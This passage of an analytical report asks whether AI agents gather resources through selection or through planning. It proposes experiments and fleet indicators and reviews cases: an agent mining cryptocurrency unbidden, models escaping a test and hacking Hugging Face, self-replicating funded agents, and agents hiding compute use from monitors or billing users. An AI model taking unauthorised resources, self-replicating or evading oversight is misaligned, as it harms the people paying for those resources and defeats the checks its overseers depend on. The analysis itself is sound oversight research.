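Training could have selected for mining. If it had done so steadily, mining should have become more common as training went on, but the report describes violations that recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time. Mining episodes would also have had to earn more reward than others. Mining itself seems unlikely to have raised reward, because it took processors away from the training, but it could have spread as a by-product. If episodes with more commands solved more tasks, training would strengthen the general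 tendency to run commands, and one of those commands might occasionally start a miner. The team could check this by comparing the rewards of episodes with and without mining, because the covariance between mining and reward determines the selection term.

The evidence for planning is also weak. The report calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" implies that mining was a means to something, but the report doesn't identify an aim that the money would have served. A more ordinary possibility is that ROME picked up the habit from its training data, which included about a million public code repositories, since public code includes mining software.

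The case therefore shows that an agent can take computing power nobody offered it, but leaves open whether the agent planned to acquire resources. The team could learn more by rerunning a version saved at the time, in isolation, on machines where mining clearly earns nothing. The agent should stop mining if it did so for money, and continue if it did so out of habit. Instead, the team tightened its restrictions and built new safety training data. That was sensible, but testing a model trained on the new data can't establish what the old one would have done.

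### A two-by-two experiment

An experimenter has to vary copying and usefulness independently to separate the mechanisms when both may be present. Existing studies each cover part of this. Pilgrim and colleagues varied the copying rule and hid it from the agents, but didn't compare useful with useless resources. *Instrumental Choices* compared useful with useless shortcuts, but involved no copying. Willis and colleagues let higher earners spread, but fixed their strategies in code. Huynh and colleagues compared selection with random choice. With a 90% risk of disaster and a population of one group, players averted the disaster in 47% of games when earnings determined which model spread, and in 76% when chance did. But the models didn't change their behaviour in response to selection. No published experiment appears to have varied both copying and usefulness independently.

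The design proposed here combines selection and planning. Four populations of 1,000 agents work on the same kind of task for 50 generations. Each agent receives 10 units of computing power and can request 10 more. In two populations, agents that hold 20 units leave 10% more successors than agents that hold 10. In the other two, a lottery with the same turnover determines which agents leave successors. Within each pair, the extra units improve the work in one population and do nothing in the other, and agents can read in their manual which is true for them. The agents never learn the copying rule and can't exchange messages, and a fixed script rewrites their prompts.

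The predictions depend on the starting mix of agents. In the first case, 5% of the agents have a fixed habit of requesting the extra units. In the second, all the agents are planners, which request the units only if doing so helps with the task. In the third, 5% are planners and the rest never request the units. The table gives the average number of units held in the first generation, before any copying, and in the fiftieth.

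| Copying | Extra units | 5% have a habit | All plan | 5% plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on units held | Useful | 10.5 → 18.5 | 20 → 20 | 10.5 → 18.5 |
| Depends on units held | Useless | 10.5 → 18.5 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Lottery | Useful | 10.5 → 10.5 | 20 → 20 | 10.5 → 10.5 |
| Lottery | Useless | 10.5 → 10.5 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 |

A habit of gathering units spreads whenever agents that hold more units are copied more, even if the units are useless. If all the agents plan, the average number of units held rises only when units are useful, and the full rise appears in the first generation. If 5% of the agents plan, the average rises only when units are useful and holding more of them leads to more copies. When units are useless, the planners don't ask for more, so they hold the same 10 units as everyone else and have no advantage. When units are useful but a lottery decides which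 agents are copied, the planners ask for more units but don't spread.

This last pattern matches the critic's rectangle, because removing either factor removes the rise. An experiment that used only useful units would miss it, because the average rises from 10.5 to 18.5 whether a habit spreads or planners spread.

The figures assume that rewriting never changes whether an agent asks. In practice it sometimes would, and the population might then fluctuate around some level without one type taking over, as happened in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. If rewriting tends to make agents ask for more, the average should rise even in the population with a lottery and useless units, so that population serves as the baseline for the others. The experimenter could also repeat the experiment after telling the agents the copying rule. Planners that want to be copied would then request even useless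 units, starting in the first generation.

The third starting population is the hardest to set up, because it needs both agents that plan and agents that don't, and successors must inherit the difference. If all the agents run on one model, as in the arithmetic market, the difference has to come from their prompts. Mixing two models may be easier, one that stops requesting useless units and one that never requests any.

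The experiment would also require a lot of computation. Each full run takes 200,000 agent-tasks, compared with about 15,000 in all thirty runs of the arithmetic market combined. Populations of 200 would need only a fifth as many agent-tasks, but only ten agents would start with the habit. In roughly 15% of runs, their lineages would die out by chance even though selection favoured them.

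## Indicators for AI systems in use

Few companies will choose at random which of their working agents to copy, so evidence about deployed systems will have to come mostly from records. Six quantities would help distinguish selection from planning, though ordinary causes can change any of them.

### Six quantities to track

The simplest indicator is how much more of a resource an agent uses than its task needs. A deployer can estimate the need by rerunning some tasks under tighter limits. If an agent used 20 units of computing power on a task, but does it equally well with 12 and fails with 10, it used at least 8 units more than it needed.

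An agent that uses a lot of resources may just be bad at budgeting. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes 60 runs in which agents had a fixed token budget for turning their own abilities into something reusable that takes little compute to run. In 21 runs the agent hit the limit, and in eight of those it hadn't delivered the required file. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it would watch the budget, then launched a script to label thousands of samples and soon ran out of tokens, with nothing gained. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) is a better test of whether agents take costs into account. It puts a price on each action and varies the budget to see whether the agent switches tools, which few other benchmarks do.

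A lineage's share of running copies is the fraction of agents now in service that descend from a given version. If AI systems gather resources through selection, acquisitive lineages should gain share. But a lineage can also gain share because of a price cut or because one large customer happens to prefer that product.

A more direct measure is the association between the resources a version acquires and how much it is later copied. This is the selection term of the Price equation, with acquisition measured before copying. For example, the deployer can compare the resources each version used in January with the number of successors it had by February. Acquisition has to be measured first because staff may raise a version's quota after deciding to copy it widely, which would make acquisition and copying correlate even though the copying decision came first.

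To measure change within a fixed version, the deployer runs the same weights, prompt and tools on the same tasks every month. Selection between versions can't change the results, but planning can, for instance if the agent keeps notes on where to find spare quota. The deployer has to decide whether those notes count as part of the version. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run, so no version of such an agent stays fixed for long.

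The rate of acquisitive acts on first deployment is the share of opportunities to take extra resources that a new version uses before anyone has copied it. A high rate is a reason to suspect planning if the setting is unlike any its ancestors worked in, but it could also come from a broad habit learned in training or from a prompt that encourages such acts. Rare acts take many runs to find. A version that takes none of its first 300 opportunities could still have a true rate of about 1%.

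Finally, the deployer can record who authorised each new copy and who pays for it. Payment records can be missing or misleading. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post on how agents might spread by themselves, notes that some hosting is free and that a user may have given an agent a card number or left it logged in to a payment account. An agent with that access could bill hosting to a user who did not order it.

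| Quantity | Who holds the data | If selection drives the rise | If planning drives the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use beyond task need | Deployer, cloud provider | Grows over generations | Can grow within a run, and falls when spare resources have no later use |
| Lineage share | Deployer for its own fleet, model providers across firms | Acquisitive lineages gain | Shares need not change |
| Acquisition and later copying | Deployer for its own fleet | Positive link | Link can be zero |
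| Change within a fixed version | Deployer | None | Can rise as the agent finds opportunities |
| Acts on first deployment | Developer, first deployers | Close to the parent version's rate | Can be high at once in new settings where resources help |
| Who authorises and pays | Deployer, cloud and payment firms | Any copier will do, human or automatic | The agent may order copies itself as a step in its plan |

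A deployer that can track only two indicators should track the link between resource acquisition and copying, which is the best single measure of selection, and changes in acquisition within a fixed version of a system, which are the best single sign of planning.

### The proposal by Rana and Singh

Rana and Singh want regulators to supplement existing risk management by assessing whether an AI deployment contains a working evolutionary loop. They list five properties to check.

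| Property | What an assessor would look for | What it reveals about mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The system can copy itself or start new instances on its own | Selection could run without people, but a planner might also copy itself |
| Heredity | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist | Selection has something to act on, but a plan could also persist this way |
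| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, new tools or self-modification | Versions can differ, by accident or by design |
| Selection | Pressure from rewards, benchmarks, engagement, markets, survival or evasion | Some traits may spread, though acquisition need not be among them |
| Access to the environment | Browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or company workflows | Both mechanisms have the means to gather resources |

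(Adapters are small add-on sets of weights that change a model's behaviour.)

The assessment would show where selection is possible, but not whether it has happened. A system could have all five properties while its resource use rose entirely through planning. The assessment could also miss selection in a fleet that lacks autonomous replication because staff do all the copying. Selection can still make such a fleet more acquisitive, just as it can change animals when people control their breeding.

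The lineage records are the more useful half of the proposal. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of each agent's prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings, which would let an investigator see what each version inherited. To calculate the selection and transmission terms, the investigator would also need the number of copies of each version and the resources each one used, neither of which is on the list. The records would also have to include the versions the developer dropped.

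Rana and Singh then tie release decisions to thresholds. A system should not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. It should run in a sandbox, and its variants should carry revocable signatures. Developers should log risky tool calls independently and run shutdown tests, specified in advance, under conditions that differ from training. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but these are yes-or-no conditions without figures, such as the number of unapproved copies that should trigger a response.

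These measures are sensible controls, but some of them make evidence harder to gather. If an agent can't rent a server, investigators can't see whether it would have. The independent log could make up for much of this if it included attempts that the sandbox blocked.

### What existing data cover

No public source appears to report any of the six quantities for agents in use. The closest available data cover how often people download and run open models, which roughly indicates lineage share.

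Download counts need cleaning before they can serve as an indicator. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, counting at most one per user per day. Even with that limit, old models look far more popular than they are, because automated software keeps downloading them. For example, one widely used program for running models downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code, though hardly anyone uses that model. The researchers therefore made a second count limited to models less than a year old. They also had to choose whether a download of a fine-tuned model counts towards its base model. If a base model has 100 downloads and its fine-tuned descendants have 300, the base model's total is either 100 or 400, depending on that choice.

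Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, compared several measures of success for about 1,500 open language models, and the measures disagree about who is winning. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as Meta's Llama models, and 69% of new derivatives in February. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model tokens in January, at 31%. Llama had fallen to zero there while it was still the parent of roughly a tenth of new derivatives. (The OpenRouter data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model made the list.)

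Lambert and Brand find that their available usage data mostly follow the same trends as downloads, while *Economies of Open Intelligence* treats OpenRouter as too narrow a sample to rely on. Neither downloads nor usage data are close to adequate for measuring copying rates. A firm can download a model once and run ten thousand agents on it. Even a perfect count of copies would not include the resources each copy acquired.

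Registries of agents describe products. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 fields of information on each of 30 widely used agents, from pricing and underlying models to guardrails. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents' behaviour. They found that 12 of the 30 agents either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach their limit, so deployers of those agents may be unable to track resource use.

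It is also hard to tell which agent is acting. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifying details that a website can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. The signature proves a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but an investigator would also want to know which copy sent it and which version that copy descends from.

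*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a research prototype that gives an individual agent its own cryptographic identity on a public blockchain. One extension deducts a running cost from the agent's account every cycle and rejects the cycle if the balance is too low. The longest reported run had 168 cycles, and the agent could not yet decide what to spend money on. An identifier like this would be much more useful for distinguishing selection from planning if it also recorded the identifier of the agent's parent.

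Incident reports should in principle reveal the most serious cases of AI systems gathering resources. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), these incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that quietly takes another team's computing quota falls far below that threshold.

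In a much larger case in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, gaining access that nobody had given them. SB 53 did not cover this hack either, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, LAist reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

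New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting requirements for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But outside researchers will learn little from California's reports about whether systems gather resources through selection or planning. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised annual totals, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). These totals can't show whether five incidents involved five unrelated systems or five copies of one system.

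### Agents that pay for themselves

An agent that earned its own hosting fees and bought more copies of itself would not need a deployer to choose it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for this. The agent must expect to earn at least what it spends on running its model, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts, and new copies must start faster than existing ones are shut down. An agent with a plan can meet both conditions, but so can a script that rents a server whenever the balance passes some level, so meeting them is not evidence of either planning or selection. Qu and colleagues think such agents could arrive soon, but found limited evidence that any can support themselves for long in realistic conditions.

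The developer Sigil makes bolder claims in advertising Automaton, software it describes as a self-improving and self-replicating agent with "No human operator required". Sigil adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." This describes how the software is supposed to work and doesn't show how many such agents have covered their costs. Sigil also mentions buying more servers for the accompanying cloud service, so at least one human is paying for hardware.

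*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is much better documented. The researchers gave six agents a starting balance of $600, with internet access and no assigned task. No agent earned enough to keep running, so from 9 May the researchers paid a "basic income" of $15 a day. Around day 85, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, a third of one day's basic income. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

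A different version of the story has spread online. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says that five agents ran out of money and shut down, while sami survived by freelancing. The newsletter warns that this comes from a single thread on X. It doesn't fit the research paper, in which all six agents lived on the allowance, or sami's blog, where *the paper got rejected here is what it cost* gives a cost of $2,370 and includes the sentence "Someone else funds the API calls."

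OpenLife provides no evidence about selection between agents, because its agents were not competing to leave successors. The agents did look for ways to earn money, but this isn't clear evidence of planning, because the researchers had changed their instructions. The default prompt had barred the agents from pursuing self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April the researchers removed that clause and told the agents that they were "artificial life". Unprompted activity rose steeply afterwards. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged on its own. They also report no attempts to seize resources or escape containment. Anyone tracking change within a fixed version would have to start again from the date of the new prompt.

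Funded agents have also produced copies in an experiment called Spore.fun, which began in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for several months in *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and promoted it on social media. If the token's total value reached $500,000, a built-in routine created offspring with a copy of the parent's settings. The design called for random changes to those settings, and for agents to destroy themselves if they didn't reach the target in time.

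This is unusually close to direct selection for acquisition, because copying depended on money raised. The founder had 2 offspring, and the next three generations had 6, 4 and 1 members. If every agent's parent was in the generation just before it, the average number of offspring per agent rose from 2 to 3, then fell to 0.67 and 0.25. By 18 May 2025, only the founder was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

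Selection for any particular trait would be hard to detect in thirteen offspring. Luck also played a large part. The first two, Adam and Eve, started with identical code, and speculators bought both of their tokens almost at once because demand was so high. Automated traders then ruined some launches, and the developers rewrote the launch procedure. They also kept a switch that could shut down any agent. No agent needed a plan to reproduce, since the reproduction routine ran automatically at the threshold.

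The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents are able to replicate themselves. Its RepliBench tests break replication into parts, including whether an agent can obtain model weights, install itself on new machines, and acquire money or computing power. A high score would show that an agent could copy itself if it tried, but only records of deployed agents can show whether any of them do.

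### Is a rise from 5% to 8% real?

Suppose a deployer checks a random sample of agents in January and finds that 5% take resources they weren't given. In June the figure is 8%. With *n* agents in each sample, the rise in standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference) is

$$z=\frac{0.08-0.05}{\sqrt{2\times 0.065\times 0.935/n}}$$

where 0.065 is the average of the two shares. Samples of 1,000 give 2.7 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a gap that large in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. Samples of 400 give 1.7, and a gap that large would occur about 9% of the time. Small samples also miss real changes. If the true share did go from 5% to 8%, samples of 400 would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors only about 40% of the time, compared with 78% for samples of 1,000.

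This shows whether the share of acquisitive agents rose in this fleet, but shared descent makes the sample much less informative about whether anything favours them. Suppose the 1,000 agents are 100 versions with 10 copies each, and all copies of a version behave alike. Then the share rose because the number of acquisitive versions went from 5 to 8 out of 100, and an increase of three versions could easily be luck.

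Copies usually aren't perfectly alike, since they have different tasks and memories. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of copies per version, and *ρ* measures how alike copies of one version are, from 0 (no more alike than unrelated agents) to 1 (identical). With 10 copies per version and *ρ* = 0.2, a sample of 1,000 agents gives about as much information as 357 unrelated agents, and the rise is only 1.6 standard errors. If the copies are identical, the sample gives as much information as 100 unrelated agents, and the rise is 0.9 standard errors.

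The same problem exists across the industry. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If a tendency to gather resources comes from the underlying model, these 30 agents may amount to little more than three independent cases.

A clearly real rise doesn't show what caused it, but its speed can rule out some causes. With a 10% copying advantage, an acquisitive version needs about five generations to grow from 5% to 8% of agents. If a deployer copies agents monthly, that growth could happen between January and June. If the whole rise happened in one week of June, copying was too slow to cause it.

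### Missing copies and moving versions

A registry can count only the copies that someone registers. If it lists 1,000 agents, of which 50 are acquisitive, and another 100 acquisitive agents run on an unreported account, the registry gives a share of 5%, but the true share is 150 out of 1,100, or nearly 14%. The missing copies are probably not a random sample, because an agent that gains access without permission is more likely to end up running somewhere unlisted. Comparing the registry with cloud bills and the model provider's logs would find some of them, but not copies of an open model on stolen machines.

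A silent update causes a different error: it makes one version look as if it changed its behaviour. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, selects the underlying model automatically. Suppose a company leaves its agent's settings alone, but the platform switches to a model that requests more computing power. The company would see usage rise without any copying in what it thinks is a fixed version, as it would expect from planning. A jump on the same day in every agent on that platform would strongly suggest a model switch, but logging the exact model behind each call would be better. The company could also keep one agent on downloaded weights as a reference, because nobody else can update those.

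The measured share of acquisitive agents can also rise because the monitor changed. If 5% of agents are acquisitive throughout, but a new monitoring model wrongly flags 3% of the rest, the measured share rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

If records leave out failed agents, acquiring resources can appear to increase copying even when it doesn't. For example, a population might have 100 resource-hungry agents and 100 thrifty ones. Half of the hungry agents exhaust their budgets and leave no successors, the other half leave 2 each, and every thrifty agent leaves 1. Both types average 1 successor, so there is no selection for resource use. But if the deployer deletes the records of the failed agents, the remaining hungry agents average 2 successors and the thrifty ones still average 1, so acquisition appears to double an agent's copying rate. A census of Spore.fun in May 2025 would have been misleading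 in the same way, because it would have found one rich agent and none of its failed descendants.

### When the indicator decides who gets copied

Once a deployer acts on an indicator, the indicator becomes part of the copying rule. If the deployer retires agents with high recorded resource use, it selects for agents with low recorded use, even if their actual use is high.

Suppose that after such a purge every remaining agent is recorded as using 10 units of computing power a day, but 5% of them actually use 20 and charge the other 10 to another team's account. The extra computing power improves their work, so staff copy them 1.1 times as often as the rest. After about 31 generations, these agents make up half the fleet. Average use has risen from 10.5 units to 15, while the recorded average is still 10.

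An indicator can miss resource use even if no agent understands the indicator, because one version of a system may happen to record its use in a way that isn't counted. An agent that does understand the indicator could start hiding its use as soon as the indicator is announced. So a fall in recorded use soon after the announcement may be especially weak evidence that actual use has fallen.

The deployer can protect itself by keeping at least one measure that the agents can't see and that isn't used to decide which agents to copy or retire. Full cloud bills for a random sample of agents would work well, since they would include the units charged to the other team. If recorded use and the audited bills start to diverge, the deployer can check whether the gap is growing between generations or within agents that nobody has replaced.
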